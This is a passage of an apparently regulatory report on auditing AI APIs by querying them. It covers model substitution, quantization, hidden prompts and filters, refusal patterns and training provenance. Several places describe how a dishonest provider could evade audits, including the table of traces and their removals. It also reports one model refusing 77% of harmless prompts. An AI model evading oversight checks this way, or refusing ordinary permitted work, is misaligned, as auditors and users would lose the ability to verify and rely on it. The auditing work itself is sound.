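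*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for answers that stay the same despite such changes, using facts at the edge of what the reference model knows. Every model gets well-known facts right, so these don't distinguish one model from another, and a model's answers about very obscure facts vary between attempts. The useful questions are those in between that the reference model answers consistently and other models often answer differently. Its consistent answers are useful even when they are wrong, because the test measures only agreement with the reference model.

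The auditor uses the official API to generate numerical facts, asks for each one again under varied prompts and settings, and keeps only those with a stable answer. Another round of questions measures how often the official API disagrees with itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened on about three of 224 questions (1.3%). To be cautious, the test uses a 99% upper confidence bound on this rate, here about 4.4%. It flags a reseller if the chance of seeing at least as many disagreements at that rate is below 5%, which for 224 valid answers means 16 or more disagreements. The calculation treats the questions as independent, although errors about related facts may occur together.

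Among 16 commercial endpoints, the test detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a cheaper price class, and it rejected none of the 16 controls, which compared the reference model with itself. It also made no errors in 90 further trials with different role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. Under the same conditions, Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 29 of 30 endpoints that were serving the model they named. One audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, plus the initial cost of finding the questions. These comparisons call for some caution, since the papers introducing API-TAIL, KBF and IRIS (a test of partial substitution) each ran a separate comparison and found their own method the best.

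### How many queries partial substitution takes

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that asks the endpoint for random digits or coin flips, and derives how much querying it needs to detect partial substitution. Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and each has its own biases, so a classifier trained on labelled answers can estimate how typical an answer is of the claimed model. An answer that is atypical enough counts as a "tell".

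Let ε be the fraction of requests that the provider sends to the substitute, and q the probability that an answer from the substitute is a tell. Suppose that the claimed model never produces one. A single query then yields a tell with probability εq, and m independent queries all fail to do so with probability

(1 − εq)^m ≤ exp(−εqm).

For the auditor to miss the substitution with probability at most δ, it is enough that exp(−εqm) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

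m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (εq).

For 10% substitution, a tell rate of one half and a 5% miss rate, the auditor needs ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 3.00 / 0.05, or about 60 queries. Halving the substituted fraction doubles this to 120. Lowering the miss rate to 1% while keeping 10% substitution raises the number only from 60 to 93.

The formula assumes that the claimed model never produces a tell. If it produces one in every hundred answers, an auditor who flags on the first tell will accuse an honest provider in 45% of 60-query audits. To keep false alarms below 5%, the claimed model must produce tells in fewer than about one in 1,200 answers. Otherwise the auditor has to count tells and test whether there are too many. Suppose 5% of the claimed model's answers contain tells. With 10% substitution the rate rises to 9.5%, and telling the two rates apart takes about 350 queries at 5% error rates. With 5% substitution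 it takes about 1,200. The number of queries needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the substituted fraction, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can avoid this growth when the substitute is sufficiently similar to the claimed model.

The auditor must also know q, which depends on a substitute that the provider chose in secret. The number of requests needed to detect the most distinctive candidate on a list will be too small to detect the least distinctive. The derivation assumes that the provider routes requests at random. If the provider always sends requests for random digits to the genuine model, ε is zero for the audit, whatever ordinary customers receive.

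In experiments with real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, the median number of queries needed to distinguish unmixed traffic from traffic partly answered by another model was about 64 at 5% substitution, 32 at 10% and 16 at 20%, as the simple formula predicts. These figures come from ranking batches of answers, without a fixed false-alarm rate. The version of the test meant for real audits fixes that rate and needs more data. With 80 queries and 30% substitution, it detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, which the researchers had classed as hard to separate, often because the two models were closely related.

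KBF also has a variant for partial substitution. In simulations that put up to ten questions into each request and ran every audit twice, the smallest substituted fraction it detected with 95% power ranged from 15% to 34% for cheap substitutes, and from 22% to 55% for substitutes of the same class as the claimed model.

A customer who wants a refund needs to know the fraction as well. If honest answers are tells at rate α₁ and a fraction f of the observed answers are tells, the estimate is

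ε ≈ (f − α₁) / (q − α₁).

With α₁ = 0.01, q = 0.5 and f = 0.06, this gives about 10%. If the substitute is not on the auditor's list, q is unknown, and setting it to 1 gives a lower bound, here 5%.

If an auditor checks the estimate as answers arrive and stops once the confidence interval excludes zero, every check adds to the error rate, as with repeated checks for changes. *SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) constructs intervals that stay valid however often the auditor checks. When a new answer arrives, the auditor simulates a few answers at each candidate fraction and divides the new answer's score by the average score of the new and simulated answers together. For each fraction, the auditor keeps a running product of these ratios and rules out the fraction if the product ever reaches 10. The true fraction's product has an expected value of 1, so the probability that it ever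 reaches 10 is at most 10%. This guarantee holds even if the score is crude, but a crude score makes the interval shrink more slowly.

Cortinovis and colleagues mixed real answers from Qwen3 8B with 10% from the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, and checked the interval estimate of the mixing fraction after each of 300 answers. Their intervals excluded the true fraction in fewer than 10% of runs. Their implementation of the IRIS interval, which Zhang and colleagues designed to be checked only once, excluded it in more than 10%.

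### Quantization

A version of the claimed model with weights stored in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 is harder to detect than a different model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models' answers from those of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing, although the same kind of classifier tells different models apart about 98% of the time. Benchmarks were little better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. Exact comparison failed because it was too sensitive. Even when the most likely token was chosen at every step, none of the answers from various API services to 100 prompts exactly matched those of the researchers' own copy.

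The evidence on Model Equality Testing is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it had high power to detect 8-bit and 4-bit quantized versions of a model. When Cai and colleagues ran it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, its power stayed below 0.2. It did better on 70-billion-parameter models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized version, it flagged the endpoint about as often as one serving only the original model. Log-probabilities gave the strongest evidence in their comparison, but an auditor can use them only if the model's weights are published and the API returns log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined provider and recommended trusted hardware.

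Later tests detect some quantization from text alone. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for the open model gpt-oss-120B with a full-precision reference. The 13 full-precision endpoints averaged 99.7 on the paper's similarity scale, and the six that used 8-bit weights or carried labels such as "Turbo" averaged 92.1. Those six also scored 5.5 and 9 points lower on two mathematics tests. The providers had labelled the endpoints themselves, so the result shows a measurable difference but no deception. IRIS found differences between 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that served the same open model. Zhang and colleagues attribute these to quantization and to differences in low-level software.

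Whether an audit should flag quantization depends on what the provider has promised. API-TAIL treats 8-bit weights as legitimate, and on short answers it also passes nearly all 4-bit endpoints. That leniency is right for a host that advertises only a model's name, but a customer who has paid for 16-bit weights needs a stricter test.

### Surveys of resellers

Several groups have used such tests to find out how common substitution is:

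| Survey | Endpoints | Compared with | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 for Llama models, at nine hosts | Meta's weights | 11 |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 28 at six resellers | A trusted endpoint for the same model | 7 |
| *Forty Questions*, October 2026 | 96 for open models, on OpenRouter | A list of 94 models | 4 |

The rates are not comparable, because the surveys cover different markets and equality tests flag changes that don't affect identification. The highest figure comes from "shadow" APIs, which resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that about 45.8% of the endpoints tested failed a fingerprint check. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another charged about seven times the going rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash and appeared to serve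 the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A low price can be a warning sign. Fang and colleagues found seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 in both a cheap and a more expensive tier. Their test flagged the cheap tier on five of these platforms and the more expensive tier on one. As their reference, they used an endpoint for the model at Amazon's Bedrock service, which they reached through OpenRouter and trusted to be genuine. They treat a flag as a reason to investigate, because a hidden prompt or an altered setting could also have changed the answers.

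## Can an auditor tell filters and hidden prompts from the model itself?

The tests for changes and substitutions can show that a deployed system's answers differ from a reference, but not which part of the system is responsible. This matters to the regulator because a model that would answer anything can look cautious behind a filter, and someone else may run the same weights without the filter.

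### One refusal rate, several explanations

Consider a filter and a model in series. The filter blocks a given request with probability f. If the request gets through, the model refuses it with probability m. The user sees an answer only if neither intervenes, so the probability of a refusal is

r = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − m).

Suppose that the filter returns the same words that the model uses to decline. These three systems then produce the same outputs:

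| Filter blocks (f) | Model refuses what reaches it (m) | User sees a refusal | User sees an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the match holds for every request, the systems are observationally equivalent, and no number of queries can distinguish them from the text alone. The auditor can measure r, but r alone does not determine both f and m. That measurement does show that neither can exceed 10% here.

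The bound is useless when a filter blocks every question on a topic, such as nerve agents. In that case f is 1, and the user sees a refusal whatever m is. The model itself might refuse all of those questions or answer them all. An auditor can't tell how it would respond, even if the provider honestly labels each block, because the model never receives the questions.

Repeating requests can sometimes help an auditor tell a filter from the model. A 10% refusal rate for a class of requests can mean that each request is refused one time in ten, or that one request in ten is always refused. An input filter with fixed rules always blocks or always passes the same text. If the auditor sends 100 requests 20 times each and most are refused once or twice, such a filter cannot be the only cause. An output filter could be, because the model's answer varies between repeats. If ten requests are always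 refused and the other ninety never are, the cause could be an input filter or a model that consistently refuses those ten.

The auditor can break the tie if a response carries some other trace of the component that produced it.

| Trace | What it suggests | How a provider could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The same refusal wording for unrelated requests | A template outside the model | Have the model write each refusal |
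| An error code or stop reason | Which component intervened, if the provider reports it honestly | Use one code for all refusals |
| An answer that stops midway | An output filter, and a model that had begun to answer | Hold answers back until the check is complete |
| A very fast refusal | A block before the model ran | Add a delay |
| More billed input tokens than the message contains | Hidden text, or a different tokenizer | Leave the hidden text off the bill |
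| Knowledge of today's date | Information from outside the weights | Withhold the date |
| Different answers from the same weights at different hosts | A difference in how the hosts serve the model | Use the same set-up at every host |

### Reading refusals

*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separately counts system-level refusals, where the request produces an error message or no output, and model-level refusals, where the model writes that it declines. The distinction is easy to apply when a provider returns an error, but if a filter returns a polite refusal, it would be counted as a model-level refusal.

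*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tried to infer the source of refusals from their pattern. The study sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The paper attributes this to Anthropic's whole access path, including any filters, rather than to the weights alone. One reason is that 99.8% of the Claude refusals received the same reason label, "safety policy", which fits a few fixed templates better than case-by-case reasoning. This is weaker evidence than a code from the provider, because the labels came from the study, not the provider, and a model can learn to refuse in set phrases.

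Another reason is that the two Claude models' refusals hardly depended on the system prompt. Across several wordings of that prompt, their refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by 27 to 87 points. A separate filter that ignores the system prompt would produce similarly stable rates. But the Claude models already refused most prompts and the other three refused almost none, so Claude's rates had much less room to rise.

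Two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, disagreed on only six of 703 matched trials. A shared filter would explain this agreement, but similar training might too. The refusal rate on harmless prompts then rose from 33% to 77% with Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have tightened a filter or trained the model to be more cautious, and the refusals alone don't show which.

An answer that stops midway is more informative than a request that fails at once, because the visible part shows that the model had begun to comply. Auditors can sometimes also identify the filter. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) determined which of four open-source guardrail models was checking an AI agent's inputs or outputs, with perfect accuracy in several set-ups. A company's private filter would not be among the candidates in such a test.

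### Response times

Some serving software can answer a request without running the model. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a program that runs safety checks, searches a store of earlier answers and chooses a model, one step after another. A safety rule or a stored answer can end this process early, but the customer still sees an ordinary API. A reply that arrives faster than a model could have written it is therefore a hint that something else produced it.

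Timing is hard to interpret when the auditor only observes it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that time to first token for the same open model varied by host, and that the developer's own endpoint was not always the fastest. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, response times at resellers were more than twice as variable as at the official API in 35% of comparisons. Either switching between models or retrying an overloaded server could cause this.

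An experiment on prompt caching avoids this problem. A server can store the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for this with prompts of 5,000 random letters. For one set of measurements, they sent a prompt up to 25 times and then timed a request that should reuse its cached results. For the other, they timed a new random prompt, which could not be in the cache. They took 250 measurements of each kind in random order.

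Without caching, both sets of times come from the same distribution, however busy the server is. Gu and colleagues compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and required a p-value below 10⁻⁸ to report caching. They detected it at 8 of 17 providers in the autumn of 2024.

Gu and colleagues then used one account to send a prompt and a second account to send a prompt with the same first 95% but a different ending. At seven providers the second account got faster responses, which means that customers shared a cache and that one customer could in principle learn what another had recently asked. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes such as ending this sharing.

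The method works because the auditor creates the difference in conditions and assigns it at random. The auditor cannot do this with a filter. They can compare how long refused and answered requests take, but these requests also differ in content, and a short refusal takes less time to generate than a long answer.

Caches can also help reveal an undisclosed switch between models. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, held 25-turn conversations through ten gateways, services that resell access to many models. Each turn resends the whole conversation, so most of the input should come from the cache. If the gateway switches models, the new model has no cache for the conversation and the reported number of cached tokens drops. The researchers also tracked the "system fingerprint", a code for the serving configuration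 that some APIs return. Both values come from the gateway's response, so a dishonest gateway could fake them.

### Billed tokens and the current date

A provider pays to process any text it adds to a request, and often passes the cost on. If the API bills for more input tokens than the auditor's message contains, something else went into the prompt. For an open model, the auditor can calculate the expected token count because the developer publishes the tokenizer and the chat template (the standard formatting around a message).

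*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the official template. Most of these cases are not evidence of a hidden prompt. Some endpoints reported fewer tokens than expected, and others gave different counts for the same message. Nine consistently reported extra tokens, but five of those reported only one extra, which is more likely to be a formatting mark than an instruction. The largest surplus was 25 tokens, on an endpoint for Llama-3.2-3B.

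For a closed model without a public tokenizer, the auditor has only a rough standard of comparison. *Forty Questions* sent "What is today's date?" to many models without a system prompt and recorded the billed input tokens:

| Model | Billed input tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 90 to 93 |
| MiniMax M3 | 181 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 | 211 |
| Palmyra X5 | 243 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,247 |

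Grok 4.7's input count was 1,235 tokens higher than GPT-4o's for every message, whatever its length. Different tokenizers can't explain this gap, because their counts for a question of a few words don't differ by a factor of a hundred. From the second request on, 1,152 of the input tokens came from the cache, so the added text was the same each time. An auditor cannot tell from the count what the text contains, which could be a style guide, a list of tools or a safety policy.

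The date question also revealed context that the API did not bill for. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 all gave the correct date, although the API billed only 11 tokens for the question. Weights cannot contain today's date, so it must have come from unbilled text or some other channel. Muse Spark 1.3, from another company, also gave the correct date, with 12 tokens billed. GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models did not, although their billed count was also 11 tokens. The billed count is therefore only a lower bound on the added context, and a normal count does not rule it out. All of these requests passed through OpenRouter, so an auditor cannot tell from the results whether OpenRouter or the model's developer supplied the date.

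An auditor can sometimes remove a hidden prompt and see what changes. The Kimi K2.5 endpoint that looked like Kimi K2 billed 19 more tokens than other hosts for the same message. When the auditor supplied a system prompt, the surplus fell to one token, presumably because the auditor's prompt replaced the host's default. The endpoint's answers kept the same character, so the default prompt did not cause the resemblance to Kimi K2. At two other suspicious endpoints, the surplus stayed the same, which means the host added its text even when the auditor supplied a prompt.

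Asking the model for its instructions is less reliable, because models invent plausible ones. One endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash listed an instruction in its visible reasoning that it was a model trained by Google, then called itself DeepSeek in its reply. *Forty Questions* treats this as weak evidence.

### The same weights in different surroundings

If several hosts really use the same published weights, differences between their answers must come from the serving layer. To check whether they do, Wang and colleagues examined tool use because they wanted a behaviour that depends more on the weights than on the prompt.

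One test gives a model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do it equally well. Models have stable preferences among such tools, so the test compares how often the endpoint and a reference pick each one, using 20 tasks repeated 50 times each. It distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 open models. It is also less prone than Model Equality Testing to reject an unchanged model because of an added system prompt. In trials of five unchanged models with three system messages each, one of them a single space, it made this error in only one of 15 cases.

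An endpoint that fails the text test but passes the tool test probably has the right weights and an altered prompt. Five of the nine OpenRouter endpoints that Wang and colleagues examined in detail billed extra tokens. The text test rejected all five, and the tool test accepted four. Nobody outside the hosts knows what those endpoints were running, so the token counts and test results at most suggest hidden prompts. Hidden prompts can also affect tool use. A system prompt from a typical agent framework caused the tool test to reject two of six unchanged models.

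Gateways add another component that can alter messages in both directions. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) ran test messages through three gateways that translate between different companies' API formats, and found changes of meaning in 978 of 1,020 cases. The test set was synthetic, so this result doesn't estimate how often ordinary conversations are affected. One gateway, Bifrost, also resends failed requests for Anthropic models to an OpenAI-compatible service by default. An auditor who gets an odd answer from "Claude" through such a gateway should check for a failed request before suspecting Anthropic.

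### Two routes to one Gemini model

The route used to reach a model can greatly affect how often it complies with harmful requests. In a test from June 2026, the tester sent the same 100 harmful requests, with the same system prompt, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through OpenRouter and through Google's own API at the same time. Eleven other models graded the answers. By their median verdict, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

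The tester then looked for the component responsible. Switching off the adjustable safety filters in Google's API did not make the model comply more often. It complied with 3 of 100 requests without the filters and 4 of 80 with them. OpenRouter offers two routes to the model, which it labels Google Vertex and Google AI Studio. By an automated count, the model complied with 27 requests through Vertex and 2 through AI Studio, although both routes reported the same dated model version. When the tester repeated 20 of the requests five times on each route, the model again complied more often through Vertex.

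On Google's own API, 73% of refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the tester's prompt, compared with about 11% on the AI Studio route and none on the Vertex route. The tester concluded that the component that determined safety was in the serving layer, where a check of the weights would miss it.

The results show only that the route affected compliance and that the adjustable filter is an unlikely cause of the difference. A hidden prompt would explain the cited rule, but the model could also have learned to cite such a rule in training, and two sets of weights under one version label would produce the same data. OpenRouter might also have forwarded the requests differently on the two routes. The tester acknowledged that the experiment could not tell these explanations apart. Anyone relying on a safety result for "Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview" faces the same problem under all of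 them, because the name and version did not determine how often the system complied.

### When the distinction matters

A customer uses the whole system and can usually ignore which part did what. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with Anthropic's default of passing flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, because organisations would deploy the system that way. Its score for Fable 5 describes the product fairly but partly reflects how Opus 4.8 performed.

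The distinction matters when someone applies a result to a different deployment, even one from the same company. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 200 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. The model scored 88.8% through the API and less in the chatbot. The chatbot had received the questions in one long conversation, which might have affected the answers, but it still scored lower when each question started a new conversation.

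If the regulator sees a system refuse a thousand questions about nerve agents, that is evidence about the system with its current filter. It is only weak evidence about how the same weights would behave at a cloud provider with a weaker filter, or in the hands of someone who stole them. The provider can also relax the filter later without changing the model. Refusals known to come from the model itself would be better evidence about the weights, although a different system prompt might still change the model's answers.

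Conversely, a poor result for the weights does not necessarily mean the product is unsafe. The open-source models in *UniSAFE* refused none of the unsafe requests, but a company that hosts one of them can put a filter in front of it. The regulator would then have to test that company's endpoint and repeat the test whenever the filter changes.

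## Can queries show what a model was trained on or copied from?

A model's training history is harder to identify than its behaviour, because different histories can produce the same answers. One developer might train on a newspaper's archive and another on web pages that quote and discuss it, and their models could still answer every query the same way. A change test may show that someone retrained a model between two dates, but not what data they used.

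People nevertheless make claims about training history, sometimes in court. Three of these claims need different evidence:

- The developer trained the model on a particular text.
- The model descends from another one, meaning that the developer started from the other model's weights.
- The developer trained the model on another model's answers, which is called distillation.

A developer who fine-tunes Meta's Llama on cooking recipes makes a descendant of Llama without using any of its answers. Training a model from random weights on a million of Llama's answers is distillation, and the resulting model is not a descendant. To show that a model was descended or distilled from another, an auditor has to show that its answers would be improbable otherwise, which requires knowing how the model would have behaved with a different history.

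### Guessing whether a model has seen a text

Models tend to do better on their training examples than on new ones. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used this in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* to guess from a classifier's predictions whether a given record was in its training data. The technique, called membership inference, worked on classifiers they had trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. For a language model, the usual measure is the loss, the average surprisal of the text's tokens. An unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

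The difficulty is to say what counts as unusual. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, write the false-alarm rate for a text x as

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S],

where T is the measure, S is the set of values that the auditor accepts as proof, and f is a model that the same developer would have obtained by training without x. In a laboratory, researchers can train many such models. An outside auditor of GPT-6 Astra knows neither the training data nor the procedure, and could not afford to repeat the training anyway.

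Even a modest laboratory audit relies on knowing how the model was trained. *EMA* (Huang, Li and Li, 2021) describes a method for testing whether a company has removed a set of images from a classifier's training data. The auditor needs the company's training algorithm to train a separate model on similar images and set the test's thresholds. On a small network for reading handwritten digits, the method correctly distinguished the training images from 2,000 others in the same collection.

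Auditors of commercial models have used substitutes for the missing comparison. One is to compare the suspected text with articles published after the model's training cutoff, which the model cannot have trained on. But later articles also mention later events, so the model may predict them less accurately whether or not it trained on the older text. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem. But the developer may have downloaded the source of those texts a year before the cutoff, in which case neither group was in the training data.

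A publisher could instead test whether the model assigns a higher probability to a published text than to drafts that were never released. Zhang and colleagues explain why this fails even in an ideal case. Suppose that J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and that "Leo Osborne" had been equally likely. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it learned the name from reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia. The publisher would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained the model on the books.

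In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that the attacks also often flag samples that merely resemble a training sample. In their view, current attacks can identify a group of similar samples that a model has memorised, but not which of those samples the developer used.

### Randomising something in advance

Someone can answer this objection by making a random choice before the developer collects the data. For example, a publisher might draw one of 1,000 meaningless strings and hide it in the code of a web page. The auditor later computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the developer did not train on the page, the model contains no information about which string the publisher drew. The chance that the drawn string has one of the k lowest losses is then at most k/1,000, whatever else the developer trained on. A rank in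 the lowest ten is therefore evidence that the developer trained on the page, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, and the auditor does not need to retrain a model. The string must be meaningless and hidden so that nobody discusses it elsewhere, a condition that "Harry Potter" does not meet.

A benchmark's publisher can use the order of its questions in the same way to detect contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, which can raise a score without any gain in ability. Suppose the publisher shuffles five questions, which have 5! = 120 possible orders, before releasing the file. An auditor computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in each order. If the developer never trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 120. If it ranks third, the p-value, which is the probability of a rank at least this high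 by chance, is 3/120 = 0.025.

A file of 100 questions has about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, so the auditor has to sample. Let m be the number of random reorderings and j the number that score higher than the published order. Then

p = (j + 1) / (m + 1).

If four of 999 reorderings score higher than the original order, p is 5/1,000 = 0.005. With 19 reorderings, p cannot fall below 1/20, however thoroughly the model has memorized the file. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that a test of this form has an exact false-alarm rate for any choice of score, provided that the original order was random.

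A low p-value shows that the developer trained on some copy of the file in its published order, but not how much this raised the score. A high p-value is weak evidence that the developer did not train on the questions, because training on paraphrased or reshuffled versions would leave no trace of that order. The test also needs log-probabilities for text the auditor supplies, which the typical commercial API does not return.

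Zhang and colleagues accept two further kinds of proof, both of which can work with text alone. The first is a watermark. A publisher uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and favours the green ones in its articles. A model trained on the articles picks up this preference, which is detectable even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. The second is verbatim recall, which needs no preparation. If a short prompt makes a model produce 50 tokens of an unusual passage, coincidence is implausible, although the model may have learned the passage from a quotation. A summary is much weaker evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from Wikipedia.

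All of these tests can show that a text was in the training data, but none can show that it was absent. If a planted string ranks 400th out of 1,000, the developer may have deleted the page, or may have trained on it once without the model retaining the string. If a company agrees to delete someone's data, that person can sometimes use the API to show that the company broke its promise, but cannot use it to confirm that the data was deleted.

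### Testing whether one model descends from another

Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's behaviour intact, so a fine-tuned model's outputs should match its parent's unusually often. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test based on this. The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and several unrelated models, then counts how often each model's output matches the suspect's. If the supposed parent matches significantly more often than the best-matching unrelated model, the auditor concludes that the suspect was derived from the supposed parent. The test needs only a modest number of prompts, but its false-alarm rate depends on how well the auditor chooses the unrelated models.

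Kuditipudi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data. They measured how often various models agreed with Pythia-1.4B:

| Model | Relation to Pythia-1.4B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A version fine-tuned for chat | Descendant | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | Separate training run on nearly the same data | 0.80 |
| A version fine-tuned on technical documents | Descendant | 0.77 |
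| Ten models from other families | None | 0.49 to 0.65 |

With the ten other models as controls, the test wrongly identified the separately trained model as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The auditor could prevent this error by adding that model to the controls, but the test would then miss the version fine-tuned on technical documents, which agrees with its own parent less than the best control does. Shared training data can thus make two models more alike than a parent and its descendant.

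*STEMMA* presents a newer test that requires only text from the suspect model but also requires logits from the supposed parent. An auditor could run it if the parent is an open model or if the parent's developer helps. The test assumes that the suspect's provider doesn't detect the test prompts or alter the answers to them.

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by using the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle this data, and a model memorizes data from late in training slightly better than data from early on. A descendant inherits this pattern, but a model from a separate training run doesn't, even if it was trained on the same texts, because its developer shuffled them differently.

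Suppose that the auditor knows the order in which the parent saw five passages, and obtains their average log-probabilities from the suspect.

| Passage | Place in parent's training order | Log-probability per token | Rank, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3.1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −2.9 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −2.4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | −2.6 | 3 |
| E | 5 | −2.2 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. If d is the difference between a passage's place and its rank, then for n passages

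ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9.

Only five of the 120 possible training orders give a correlation of at least 0.9. One matches the ranks exactly, and the other four each swap one pair of neighbours. The p-value is therefore 5/120, or about 0.04.

Real correlations are far smaller, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. For two unrelated models, the correlation over n passages varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so reaching a p-value of 0.001 with a true correlation of 0.01 takes roughly 95,000 passages. With a correlation of 0.001, it takes a hundred times as many. The auditor can reduce the number needed by subtracting each passage's log-probability under an unrelated reference model, which helps correct for some passages being easier to predict than others.

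The researchers applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, using 100,000 passages for Pythia and at least a million for OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three small models derived from Pythia showed little or no sign of their origin, but further training had also made them much worse at predicting the original training text. Six unrelated models had p-values above 0.1, as expected. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. One widely used Pythia model fits the order of a different dataset from the one named in its documentation, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

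A black-box auditor can run a rougher version of this test by sending the first 16 tokens of a training passage and checking whether the first token of the reply matches the next token of the passage. With one reply to each of three million such prompts, the test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B. The paper estimates that a test with log-probabilities would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini. That covers 56 million one-token requests, so a provider's rate limits could be a bigger obstacle than the price. A chat endpoint may also answer the fragment instead of continuing it, which would weaken the signal.

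The greater restriction is that someone must know the order of the parent model's training data. Developers of closed models know this order but rarely publish their data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that these developers disclose part of the order, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles, to a third party.

If the auditor can't send prompts and has only a collection of the suspect's text, the test either needs a large amount of text or fails after the suspect has had a little further training. One version, which looks for phrases from the training data, needed more than a million tokens to reach a median p-value below 0.05. Another retrains copies of the parent on a reshuffled final portion of its data, then checks whether the original parent assigns the suspect's text a higher probability than the copies do. In tiny models, 320 tokens were enough, but the test lost its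 power once the suspect had trained on additional data equal to 1% of the parent's.

A low p-value shows only that the suspect is not independent of the parent's training run. Inherited weights are the obvious explanation, but training on the parent's answers (distillation) would also break independence if those answers carry enough of the pattern. The experiments tested modified copies of the parents' weights, so the results don't show whether the test can detect distillation.

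### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

A distilled model does not have to share any weights with its teacher, so evidence of distillation has to come from records of who requested the teacher's answers or from similarities between the two models.

American accusations against Chinese developers have mostly relied on records. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude. The most detailed public accusation came that September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describe millions of requests to American models, some sent through proxies that hide the customer's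 identity. They allege, for instance, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The advisory's sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models queried and the abilities sought, but do not compare any answers. Some dates are also hard to reconcile, since the advisory dates DeepSeek's R1 to early 2025 but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that August and September, among the sources for R1 and V3. The original R1 could not have learned from those two models, though later versions could have.

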